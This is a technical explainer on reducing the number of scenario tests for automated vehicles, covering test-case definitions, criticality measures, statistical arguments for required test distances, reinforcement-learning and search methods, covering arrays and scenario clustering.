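# Reducing the number of scenario tests for automated vehicles: reinforcement learning, other search methods and their limits

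## Scenarios, test cases and what "reducing" them can mean

Scenario-based testing assesses the safety of automated vehicles by putting their driving software in chosen traffic situations, mostly in simulation, and checking how it behaves. Developers turned to it because the older method, driving far enough to support a statistical claim about safety, would take an impractical number of kilometres. Regulators also rely on it. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026, and manufacturers must demonstrate safety through a combination of simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). European Union approval rules have included a minimum set of traffic scenarios since 2022, as Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) note in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis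 for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers for *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and call the number of possible traffic scenarios "virtually infinite". Test-case reduction refers to methods for testing with fewer scenarios, though people mean at least four different things by "fewer".

### From a description to a test case

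An automated car is driving along a motorway when a slower car from the neighbouring lane moves in just ahead of it. Engineers call this a cut-in. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) named this level of description the functional scenario. It is a description in words that experts can discuss when they look for hazards.

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each parameter a range. For the cut-in, the parameters might be the automated car's speed (40 to 60 km/h), the other car's speed (20 to 50 km/h), the gap between them (5 to 50 metres) and the other car's sideways speed as it cuts in (0.5 to 2 metres per second). Real specifications include more parameters. For example, the annex on critical scenarios in United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) Regulation No. 157, which covers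 automated lane keeping systems, adds lane width, road gradient, friction, lighting and weather, among others. Engineers can also attach conditions to the ranges, such as requiring the other car to be slower, and a probability distribution showing how often each value occurs in real traffic (the exposure distribution).

Fixing one value for every parameter gives a concrete scenario, such as speeds of 60 and 40 km/h, a gap of 20 metres and a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. If the logical scenario is a box with one dimension per parameter, a concrete scenario is a single point in the box. A simulator can run a concrete scenario, but it becomes a test case, with a result that can be judged a pass or a fail, only once someone adds the criteria for passing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) takes this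 definition of a test case from the international standard on the safety of intended functionality.

In this scheme, "concrete scenario" can mean either what a tester specifies before a run or what a log contains afterwards, and the difference matters for counting tests. The parameter values set how the situation begins, but the automated car then reacts, and other drivers may react to it. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the two meanings in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. New driving software may brake earlier, which changes how the traffic around the car behaves from then on, so a recording made with an older version cannot replace a run with the new one.

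### What happens in a run

A run is one execution of a test case against one version of the system under test, here the driving software. The simulator stores the state of the road, moves the other vehicles and computes what the sensors would register. The driving software takes those readings and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then advances the world by a fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. Afterwards, a rule called the test oracle determines from the record whether the run passed or failed.

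*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) expresses this in notation that will be useful later. Let x be the sequence of disturbances that the tester introduces, such as the other car's movements. The simulator and the driving software together act as a function f that turns x into a sequence of states, s = f(x). A safety requirement ψ is a condition on that sequence, and a run fails when f(x) does not satisfy ψ. The field calls this approach black-box testing because the tester only needs to supply x and observe s, without knowing how the software works inside.

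The oracle is best treated as separate from the simulator, because simulators handle collisions differently. In the experiments of Schütt and colleagues, one simulator stopped as soon as two vehicles crashed. The other let the vehicles pass through each other and continue to their destinations, so the researchers could detect a collision only by computing distances from the record.

Even "no collision" can't be applied as a simple rule, because no driver could avoid a collision in some cut-ins. Regulation No. 157 therefore uses a simulated competent and careful human driver for comparison. In one of UNECE's two driver models, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. If the gap is 5 metres when the other car starts to leave its lane, and the automated car is closing at 20 km/h (5.56 metres per second), the model driver would begin braking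 at 1.15 seconds, but the gap closes after 0.9 seconds. If the other car has moved across by then, the collision counts as unpreventable. In the alternative model, the driver anticipates the risk and brakes in proportion to it, but never harder than 6 metres per second squared, compared with about 7.6 in the first. The two models can classify borderline cases differently, so the number of "failures" depends partly on which one is used as the oracle.

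### Time to collision

A pass or a fail is a crude result. Two runs may both end without contact, one with metres to spare and the other with centimetres, and a tester looking for failures would want to know which was which. Criticality measures supply a score for how dangerous a traffic state is. The best known is time to collision (TTC), which the traffic researcher Hayward introduced in 1972 and which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists as the most used. For a car following another in the same lane,

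TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂), if v₁ > v₂,

where d is the gap from the front of the following car to the rear of the one ahead, v₁ is the follower's speed and v₂ the leader's. If the follower is no faster, TTC is infinite. In the concrete scenario above, a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 5.56 metres per second give 3.6 seconds. The human-driver comparison in Regulation No. 157 puts the danger threshold for a cut-in at 2 seconds.

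The formula is a special case of a broader definition. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines TTC as the shortest time until two road users meet under some prediction of their movement, or infinity if the predicted trajectories never meet. The usual prediction is that both keep their present velocity. This works well for car-following but badly at intersections, where two paths may cross while the predicted positions almost never coincide at the same instant. TTC is then infinite in scenes that any driver would find alarming. The same problem occurs at the start of a cut-in, because a constant-velocity prediction contains no collision while the other car is still travelling straight in its own lane.

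TTC also doesn't measure how severe a crash would be or how difficult it is to avoid. A gap of 40 metres with a speed difference of 40 km/h has the same TTC as the example above, 3.6 seconds, but avoiding contact takes twice the braking (1.5 rather than 0.8 metres per second squared, from the formula (v₁ − v₂)² / 2d). Westhofen and colleagues therefore advise combining several measures.

Testers score a whole run by reducing its TTC values to one number, often the minimum. An automated search can use that number as its fitness function, the measure of how near a run came to failure. A search that relies on this score alone will tend to miss failures that the score doesn't reflect.

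### How the number of cases grows

The most direct way to test a logical scenario is to divide each parameter's range into steps and run every combination. With 10 parameters and 5 values each, that makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 concrete scenarios, all of them variants of one cut-in. If each run takes a minute, a single simulator would need about eighteen and a half years. If randomness in the simulation means each case needs three runs, and the developer tests twenty software versions, the total is 585,937,500 runs. An eleventh parameter with five values would multiply these figures by five.

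The grid is also coarse. Five evenly spaced values between 5 and 50 metres are 5, 16.25, 27.5, 38.75 and 50, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only at gaps of 18 to 26 metres. Halving the spacing would require nine values per parameter and about 3.5 billion combinations. Testers often infer results between the tested values by assuming that a small change in the parameters makes a small change in the outcome. Neurohr and colleagues (2020) warn that this assumption is doubtful for automated vehicles, because the machine-learning components that interpret sensor data can misclassify an object after a minor change in the input.

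Instead of running a grid, one can use each result to choose the next run. Schütt and colleagues describe a loop in which one chooses parameter values, simulates and scores the run, and lets an optimisation algorithm propose new values. They used about 400 runs on an intersection scenario with three parameters, one of which turned out hardly to matter. A grid with five values per parameter would have only 125 points, so a guided search does not necessarily take fewer runs. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on how fine a grid one would otherwise have needed.

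### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The loop just described fixes all parameters before the run begins. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, can make choices during the run as well. In this field the learner usually plays the other traffic and the driving software under test stays fixed. (Developers also use reinforcement learning to train driving software, which is a different undertaking.)

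At each step the learner receives a state, such as the positions and speeds of both cars. It selects an action: the car cutting in might accelerate, brake or steer. It then receives a reward, a number that the tester has defined, perhaps 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, or something more gradual based on TTC. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one complete sequence from start to finish, which here means one run. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode:

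G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from a given state or from taking a given action in that state.

The other car can wait until the automated car has committed itself before moving across, which no list of starting values could specify. This flexibility makes the space to search much larger. With a choice of four actions each second, a 15-second run allows more than a billion action sequences. Training may take thousands of episodes, and each one is a run, so all of them belong in the executed-case count, the number of runs carried out.

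### Four meanings of "fewer tests"

Sometimes "fewer tests" means a smaller set that engineers choose before they run anything, such as a few hundred of the 9.8 million cut-ins. The smaller set is then judged by its coverage, meaning how much it reveals of what the full set would have revealed.

In much of the search literature, reducing tests means needing fewer runs to make the software fail. Corso and colleagues call this task falsification and define it as finding any x for which f(x) violates ψ. Researchers judge a method by how many runs it needs to find the first failure, or by how many distinct failures it finds within a fixed budget. A stricter version of the task is to find the failing x that is most likely to occur in real traffic.

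Estimating a failure rate is another matter. The quantity sought is

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

the average, over disturbances as they occur in traffic, of an indicator that equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it passes. The measure of success is the number of runs needed to reach a stated precision, say a 95% confidence interval no wider than 20% either side of the estimate. Without an exposure distribution the number has no meaning, since the same software fails more often where drivers cut in more tightly.

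Finally, a manufacturer may want to do less driving on real roads and test tracks. This reduction is measured in kilometres or track days, and it is valid only to the extent that simulated results agree with physical ones.

A method can improve one of these without improving the others. Suppose software fails in one of every 100,000 cut-ins in traffic. A tester who samples those cut-ins at random would need 100,000 runs on average to find the first failure. A search that favors small gaps and high closing speeds might need only 200, a 500-fold improvement. But the tester still wouldn't know the failure rate, because the search looks for dangerous cut-ins regardless of how often they occur. It might have needed the same 200 runs if the dangerous combination made up one in 1,000 cut-ins, or one in 10 million. The search may also find few of the possible failures. *Failure Probability Estimation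 for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

The failure rate on a set chosen in advance can mislead in a similar way. If engineers pick 50 cut-ins to be as different from one another as possible and the software fails 5, the 10% failure rate doesn't measure how often it would fail in cut-ins on the road, because those five situations could be common or very rare.

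*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes falsification, because mapping where failures lie turns up actual failures, and the most likely ones can then be picked out. That seems right, but the method may take more runs than falsification alone, since a developer who needs only one failure to start debugging has no use for the runs that map the others.

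Road testing is the most separate of the four. Cutting a simulation campaign from 10,000 runs to 100 saves computing time but does not reduce driving. Replacing a week on the test track with 10,000 simulated runs reduces physical testing, even though it increases the number of executed cases.

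## How much testing a safety claim requires

The amount of evidence a developer needs to claim that failures are rare enough depends on how rare they have to be. Carmakers work this out under ISO 21448, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022. A revision is at an early stage, and ISO began studying a working draft in July 2026.

The standard covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns danger from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. An example is an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a car. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics.

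### From hazardous behaviour to pass or fail

Analysts first list the hazardous behaviours the vehicle might show. For example, an emergency braking system might brake without reason, which could cause the car behind to hit the vehicle. Analysts can drop a behaviour from the list if people can generally control the resulting hazards or if no harm would follow, but unintended braking meets neither condition.

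They then set an acceptance criterion, the highest tolerable rate of harm. ISO (2022) gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. In the standard's worked example for emergency braking, unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines this example in detail. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions (invented figures), the limit is one unintended braking per 2 million km. An analyst can tighten this limit with a safety factor. The comparison is strict because not every needless braking ends in a collision, but it is also lenient because emergency braking can't prevent all the human collisions used as the benchmark.

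Because an acceptance criterion doesn't specify a test, the developer also sets a validation target, which defines how much testing to do and what result would show that the criterion is met, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. One criterion may need several targets. The developer then runs the tests and compares the result with the target to determine a pass or fail.

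### The failure-free distance

The step from criterion to target is a short calculation. Suppose a hazardous behaviour occurs R times per kilometre on average. If the events are independent, never coincide and keep the same average rate throughout, the number X that occur in τ kilometres follows the Poisson distribution:

P(X = k) = e^(−Rτ) · (Rτ)^k / k!

For k = 0 this is e^(−Rτ), the probability of seeing no event at all. Let A be the highest acceptable rate. A system exactly at the limit would complete the distance without an event with probability e^(−Aτ), and a worse system would do so less often. The tester chooses α, the largest acceptable chance that a system worse than the limit passes by luck, and sets e^(−Aτ) = α. Solving for the distance gives

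τ = −ln(α) / A

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0, so the test must cover three times the average distance between events at the limit. In the braking example that is 6 million km. The routes must also resemble the driving that the system will do in service, or the rate measured on them won't carry over.

ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67%, and that 99% would require 4.6 times the test distance. The formula gives a factor of about 4.2; 4.6 would be right for a starting level of 63%. Either way, a developer can make the test several times shorter by choosing a lower confidence level, without learning anything more about the car.

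The formula makes it unlikely that an unacceptable system will pass, but a good system can still fail. A system whose true event rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing the distance without an event, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. If an event occurs, the tester can't simply keep driving until the results look better, because each extension gives an unacceptable system another chance to pass by luck. The test can allow one event if that is decided in advance, but the required distance then rises from 3.0/A to 4.7/A.

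*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to deaths on US roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

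That mileage is the minimum, and it assumes the fleet has no fatal crash. If a fleet's death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths (calculated as (1.96/0.2)²), which takes 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Claims about more common events require much less driving. For reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

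Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could drive the distances needed to assess fatality rates before releasing a vehicle, but a company can reach them afterwards. The robotaxi operator Waymo has reported more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. An earlier analysis, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles through March, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles in three months. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about crash rates, but the company could obtain it only by putting the cars on public roads.

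### Counting runs instead of kilometres

The same argument works for simulated runs. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

which for small p is almost the same as −ln(α)/p. For a failure probability of one in a million at 95% confidence, n is 2,995,731, or about 3 million runs without a single failure. At a minute per run, one simulator would need 5.7 years, but a thousand simulators would need about two days.

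The failure rate p depends on the exposure distribution, so the calculation holds only if the tester draws every run at random from that distribution, independently of earlier results. A guided search meets neither condition.

Suppose the software overlooks motorcycles that cut in at dusk about 40 metres ahead, which make up one in 10,000 cut-ins. Three million random runs would include about 300 of them, so the tester would almost certainly find the fault. A search guided by time to collision would concentrate on small gaps and might finish 3 million runs without trying a single motorcycle at 40 metres. If the tester then put N = 3 million into the formula, they would conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million, when the true rate is a hundred times that.

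Finding no failures in a search designed to find them may be stronger evidence of safety than finding none in the same number of random tests. But to calculate how much stronger, the tester would need to know how likely the search was to find a failure if the failure rate were above the limit. The search's success on other software is only a rough guide to that. Neurohr and colleagues ask whether optimisation algorithms reliably reach every separate region of critical scenarios, since a search can miss one region however many tests it runs in the others. Importance sampling also favours dangerous cases, but the tester knows how much more often it draws them and can correct for this when estimating the failure rate.

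Repeated runs can inflate the count as well. If the simulation has no randomness, running one concrete scenario a thousand times yields one observation.

### Ten ways to need less driving

Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with funding from the supplier Continental, reviewed ten proposals for reducing the distance that the formula requires. They assessed whether each proposal's effect can be calculated, what might make the result invalid, what is still missing before it can be used, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. They note that the ratings are their own judgement.

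| Approach | How it would reduce driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | Allows more hazardous behaviour than harm, since only some of it causes harm | Wrong if analysts overlook dependencies |
| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | Measures the trigger and the response separately | Values from an earlier system may not carry over |
| Redundancy | Sets easier targets for components that back each other up | The components may fail for the same reason |
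| Lower certainty | Accepts less confidence or a smaller safety factor | Hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates the evidence continuously | Badly chosen hypotheses remove the guarantee |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds prior knowledge, for example about earlier vehicles | No standard way to express that knowledge |
| High-yield routes | Favours roads where failures are likely | No established correction for the bias |
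| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses to failures | Depends on the measure of a near miss |
| Virtual field testing | Replays recorded drives to new systems | No published, validated way to adapt recordings to new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Replaces driving with chosen situations | No direct conversion to kilometres |

They conclude that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace road testing. Some gaps are smaller than others. Decomposing the acceptance criterion, for instance, needs only guidance and practical examples, not further research. If one in 20 unintended brakings would lead to a collision, a limit on collisions translates into a limit on brakings that is 20 times higher, and the required test distance falls by the same factor. However, the one-in-20 figure needs its own evidence, and it may depend on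 the system if the system drives continuously, because such a system partly determines the situations it gets into.

Some of the apparent savings come from assumptions. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses their beliefs about the failure rate before the test. The failure-free distance required at 95% is 3.0/A with a flat prior and 1.9/A with Jeffreys' prior, a widely used alternative that puts more weight on rates near zero. This 36% reduction comes from the choice of prior and requires no additional evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend staying with the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

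Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses, so it doesn't require waiting for collisions. An analyst records how close each encounter came to a collision and fits a distribution to the most extreme values. In the studies that Betschinske and colleagues cite, the estimated rates were consistent with traffic statistics and required much less driving than the failure-free test would. But the estimates were sensitive to the choice of criticality measure, and the mathematical conditions for the extrapolation may not hold in every application.

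### Sequential testing

A failure-free test ends in failure at the first event, even if the system is much better than required. The statistician Abraham Wald published an alternative in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses as the kilometres accumulate. Under the first, the mean distance between events is θ₀, the shortest that is acceptable. Under the second it is θ₁, a longer distance that the developer hopes to demonstrate. After k events in d kilometres, the tester accepts the system if

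d ≥ [ln((1 − β)/α) + k · ln(θ₁/θ₀)] / (1/θ₀ − 1/θ₁)

α is again the chance of accepting a system at the limit, and β is the chance of rejecting one that is as good as θ₁. A second line marks where to stop and reject the system, and the test continues while the results stay between the two lines.

With θ₀ = 1 million km, θ₁ = 2 million km, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, a system that has no events passes after ln(16)/0.5 ≈ 5.5 million km. Each event adds 1.4 million km to the distance needed to pass. The system fails if, for example, a third event occurs within the first million kilometres.

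In this example, the sequential test is longer than the failure-free test, which would take 3 million km. But the failure-free test would reject a system as good as θ₁ 78% of the time, compared with 20% for the sequential test. A fairer comparison is with a fixed-distance test that has the same two error rates as the sequential test, which takes 19.4 million km and allows up to 12 events. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test would average about 12 million km for a system at θ₁, roughly a third less. Betschinske and colleagues likewise see the sequential test's main advantage as the freedom to continue after an event, rather than a shorter minimum distance.

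Both θ₀ and θ₁ must be at least as strict as the acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a 2024 proposal for driver-assistance systems because it set θ₁ below the acceptable distance. This shortens the test, but the chance that an unacceptable system passes can then exceed α.

### Splitting a hazard into trigger and response

A car can't hit an object that isn't there. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, use this to divide one very rare event into two more common ones:

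collisions per km = objects per km × P(collision | object)

The first factor is how often the trigger occurs, which depends on the road, and the second is the probability that the car responds badly to it. ISO included the method in an annex to ISO 21448.

In one example, a car drives straight ahead at constant speed and has to stop for stationary objects. The target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If road data show less than one object per 100 km, and tests show that the car fails to stop for fewer than one in 1,000 objects, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per km, which meets the target. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%.

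In one example, splitting the target cuts the required road distance by a factor of almost 90. For a target of one collision per million km at 90% confidence, the failure-free formula gives 2.3 million km. Vaicenavicius and colleagues split this target into at most one object per 1,000 km and at most one miss per 1,000 objects, and assume that the true values are half of these. To have an 80% chance of establishing each bound, they need about 26,500 km of road driving to count objects, and 15,922 approaches to an object.

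At one object per 2,000 km, a car would still need 32 million km of ordinary driving to approach 15,922 objects. The saving therefore depends on staging the approaches on a track or in a laboratory, and it is valid only if the staged objects are as hard to detect as real ones. The sample will also leave out objects that the car missed if engineers keep only the moments when its sensors reported an object nearby.

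Vaicenavicius and colleagues present a deliberately simple case in which needless braking does no harm. Betschinske and colleagues consider how to estimate the rate of needless braking. An emergency braking system often predicts a collision wrongly without acting on the prediction, so the rate of needless braking is the rate of false predictions times the share that lead to braking. If false predictions are much more common than needless braking, a road test can establish the rate of false predictions sooner. Recordings from an earlier vehicle could supply the data for estimating the share. But the developer would have to show that the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new car, and there is no established way to do so.

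### From scenarios to kilometres

Scenario-based testing could extend this split to all of driving. If eᵢ is the number of times per kilometre that a car meets scenario i, and pᵢ is the probability that it fails there, then

failures per km = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + u

where u is the contribution of scenarios that nobody has listed. Traffic data supply the encounter rates, and simulation supplies the failure probabilities.

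Scenario tests in a simulator can skip the uneventful kilometres that make up most driving, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation exactly without putting anyone at risk. Neurohr and colleagues add that the test effort falls considerably if there are sound arguments for excluding whole classes of scenario. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2021), by Erwin de Gelder and colleagues, estimates risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs per hour of driving by the simulated outcomes, and applies the method to an example system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) proposes tracing each cause of a hazard to a class of scenarios and giving each class its own validation target, with a required coverage and confidence bound. A developer could then check the targets using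 both simulation and road tests.

Betschinske and colleagues acknowledge that researchers widely regard scenario-based testing as the more efficient method and that it will shape future practice, but they call the reduction in total effort unproven. Their main reason is that a number of scenarios cannot be converted directly into kilometres, while acceptance criteria and validation targets for road testing are rates and distances.

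If each of the 3 million simulated cut-ins covers 300 metres, the car has driven 900,000 km in simulation. If a real car meets a cut-in every 10 km, the same runs represent the cut-ins from 30 million km of traffic. A claim about cut-ins should use the second figure, provided that the runs came from the exposure distribution, but that figure is not evidence about pedestrians or roadworks. Betschinske and colleagues discuss one published method that estimates an equivalent mileage from the average length of a scenario, with cautious assumptions about overlap. The method gives the number of scenarios to test but does not identify which ones.

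Separate targets for each class don't remove the difficulty, and they increase the amount of testing required. Suppose a developer divides the acceptable rate A equally among ten classes and wants 95% confidence overall. Each class must then meet a limit of A/10 at 99.5% confidence, and the failure-free formula gives 53/A for each class instead of 3/A for the whole. Skipping the uneventful kilometres may more than make up for this increase, depending on how rarely the situations occur and what a run costs.

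Betschinske and colleagues found that published applications are mostly small and simple, so nobody has yet demonstrated the savings at industrial scale. Research has shown that outcomes don't always change smoothly between tested parameter values. There are no accepted thresholds for sufficient coverage, and a complete description of everything that can affect a car on the road is probably impossible.

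This last objection concerns u, which more simulated runs of the listed scenarios can't reduce. ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios as well as known ones, and for the unknown ones it recommends methods including real-world exploration and long-term fleet tests. According to the failure-free formula, a developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that a car meets an unlisted kind of situation less than once per million km would have to record 3 million km of representative driving without encountering one.

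## Selecting fewer cases before anything is run

A developer can pick a few hundred cut-ins from the grid of 9,765,625 without running the current software. The developer can choose them using the parameter values alone, the similarity between scenarios, or test results from earlier versions of the software. Each method assumes something about where failures occur. If that assumption is wrong, the selected tests miss failures, and the results do not show that any are missing.

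### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of parameters, a few values for each, and constraints that exclude impossible combinations. An algorithm turns these into a covering array, a table in which every row is a test case and every combination of values for any t parameters appears in at least one row. The number t is the array's strength, and testing with t = 2 is called pairwise testing.

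A small array can be built by hand. Suppose the road is dry or wet, the light is day or night, and the vehicle cutting in is a car or a motorcycle, which makes eight combinations. Write down the four combinations of road and light, then fill in the last column so that each vehicle appears once with each road surface and once with each kind of light:

| Test | Road | Light | Vehicle cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|
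| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Motorcycle |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Motorcycle |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Car |

Every pair of values appears in some row, so four tests replace eight. The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with two values each need six tests instead of 1,024.

Suppose the software fails to detect motorcycles only at night on a wet road. Test 4 has a wet road at night, test 3 a motorcycle on a wet road and test 2 a motorcycle at night, but no test has all three, so the software passes every test. An array of strength 3 would reveal the fault, but with only three parameters it would require running all eight combinations.

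For the cut-in with ten parameters and five values each, any two parameters have 25 combinations of values. Each row contains exactly one of them, so a pairwise array needs at least 25 rows. An array for triples needs at least 125 for the same reason. The minimum is somewhat higher in both cases, because arrays of exactly 25 or 125 rows exist only for up to six five-valued parameters. Both arrays are still far smaller than the full grid of 9.8 million cases.

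Random traffic does not fill such a table evenly. In *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation*, Adolph and Kraus (2024) simulated 9,484 drives through an intersection where a roadside sensor reports pedestrians to the car by radio. In 567 drives, the sensor detected a pedestrian without locating them while the light was red, and the transmission to the car succeeded. The same situation with a failed transmission occurred in only 24 drives, and neither combination occurred while the light was yellow. A covering array would include each of these combinations at least once, however rare.

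The method assumes that a failure depends on no more than t parameters at a time. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, cite research on software such as servers and databases in which strengths of four to six were enough to reveal all faults. Nobody has established the strength that driving systems need. At strength six, the cut-in would take at least 15,625 tests, still 625 times fewer than the full grid.

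Klück and colleagues generated arrays for two prototype emergency braking systems, using a model with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. The pairwise array had 978 cases and covered 42% of three-way combinations and 13% of four-way combinations. The three-way array had 21,418 cases. On the first system, the pairwise array produced no crashes into the vehicle ahead and the three-way array produced two. That difference may come from size alone, since 9,780 randomly chosen cases produced one such crash, about the same rate as the three-way array. On the second system, the three-way array produced 286 frontal collisions with the second pedestrian and the random cases produced none, so the systematic coverage seems to have helped there.

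An array also tests only the values on its list, and the method doesn't determine which values or what strength would be enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports the criticism that combinatorial testing lacks a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. One partial remedy is to let each row specify intervals. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how testers draw values at random from those intervals, often according to their real-world probabilities, then group the values and run only the centre of each group.

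### Grouping similar scenarios

The grouping step in that procedure is an example of clustering, which testers also apply to whole collections of recorded or simulated scenarios. They describe each scenario in numbers, compute how far apart the scenarios are, group those that are close together and keep one or a few from each group. The smaller collection can represent the original only if the software behaves much the same in all the scenarios within a group.

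Much depends on how the distance is defined. Suppose a car's speed at one-second intervals is 15, 15, 10 and 5 metres per second in one run and 15, 10, 5 and 5 in another. Comparing them second by second gives a total difference of 10, although the car brakes in the same way and only starts a second earlier. Dynamic time warping allows for this by matching one value to several neighbouring values in the other recording. For recordings a and b, it computes

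D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

where D(i, j) is the smallest total difference between the first i values of a and the first j values of b. In the example the final distance is 0. This is useful for recognising the same manoeuvre in different recordings, but one second of delay can also decide whether a car stops in time.

Schütt and colleagues applied dynamic time warping to their roughly 400 runs of an intersection scenario, in which the automated car turns right while other vehicles block its view of a pedestrian. They compared the car's trajectories in one analysis and how the criticality measures changed over time in others. They then converted the distances to similarities, projected the runs into a few dimensions and clustered them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying densely together. The tester does not have to choose the number of clusters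 in advance, but must set the neighbourhood size and the minimum number of points per cluster.

They represented each cluster mainly by the corners of its outer boundary, expecting these extreme cases to vary most in behaviour and criticality. When they clustered by trajectory, criticality was highest where the borders between clusters met, so a central case would lie away from the most critical ones. They selected 15 corners and one central case from each of two clusters, giving a set of 32.

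This reduction of about 92% came after all 400 runs, so it saves simulation only when a developer tests a later version on the 32 cases. Schütt and colleagues left for future work the questions of how well the set covers the logical scenario and how likely it is to miss unknown critical cases. They obtained no reduced set for a second scenario, in which two cars meet at a T-intersection, because the boundary method requires convex clusters and the critical clusters were not convex. One cluster in that scenario contained crashes caused by the automated car as well as crashes caused by the other car. If the case chosen to represent the cluster were a crash the other car caused, the reduced set could leave out the automated car's mistakes.

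Computing the distances also takes time, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of scenarios. Schütt and colleagues give about 3 hours for 300 scenarios and 15 days for 3,375, the number in a grid with 15 values for each of three parameters.

### Autoencoders

Instead of defining the distance by hand, a tester can have a neural network learn a more useful description of each scenario. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a scenario x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the scenario from z. Training reduces the reconstruction error,

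‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction. Because z is much shorter than x, the network can't simply copy its input and must find regularities in it. The tester then clusters the values of z.

Clustering compressed descriptions of scenarios can separate collision types much better than clustering the raw features. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) tested this on three types of collision in one-way traffic and reports a purity of 0.58 for the raw features and 0.99 for the compressed descriptions. Purity is the share of scenarios that belong to the most common type in their cluster, so with compressed descriptions almost every scenario was grouped with others of the same collision type. A given driving system might still fail in only some of the scenarios in a cluster.

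The features that help to reconstruct a scenario may also have little to do with safety. In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) warn that ordinary clustering can overemphasise superficial properties, such as the number of vehicles or their speeds, and so separate two cut-ins. Their network compresses a description of nine vehicles over four seconds, which gives each vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration in two directions. To make the network focus on behaviour, they also train it to predict from the compressed description which manoeuvre the car made and how strongly each neighbouring vehicle influenced it. The tester chooses the number of clusters beforehand.

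Since those inputs contain no vehicle type, a motorcycle and a lorry that follow the same path look identical. If the software recognises lorries but fails to detect motorcycles, no clustering of these data could separate the failures from the passes.

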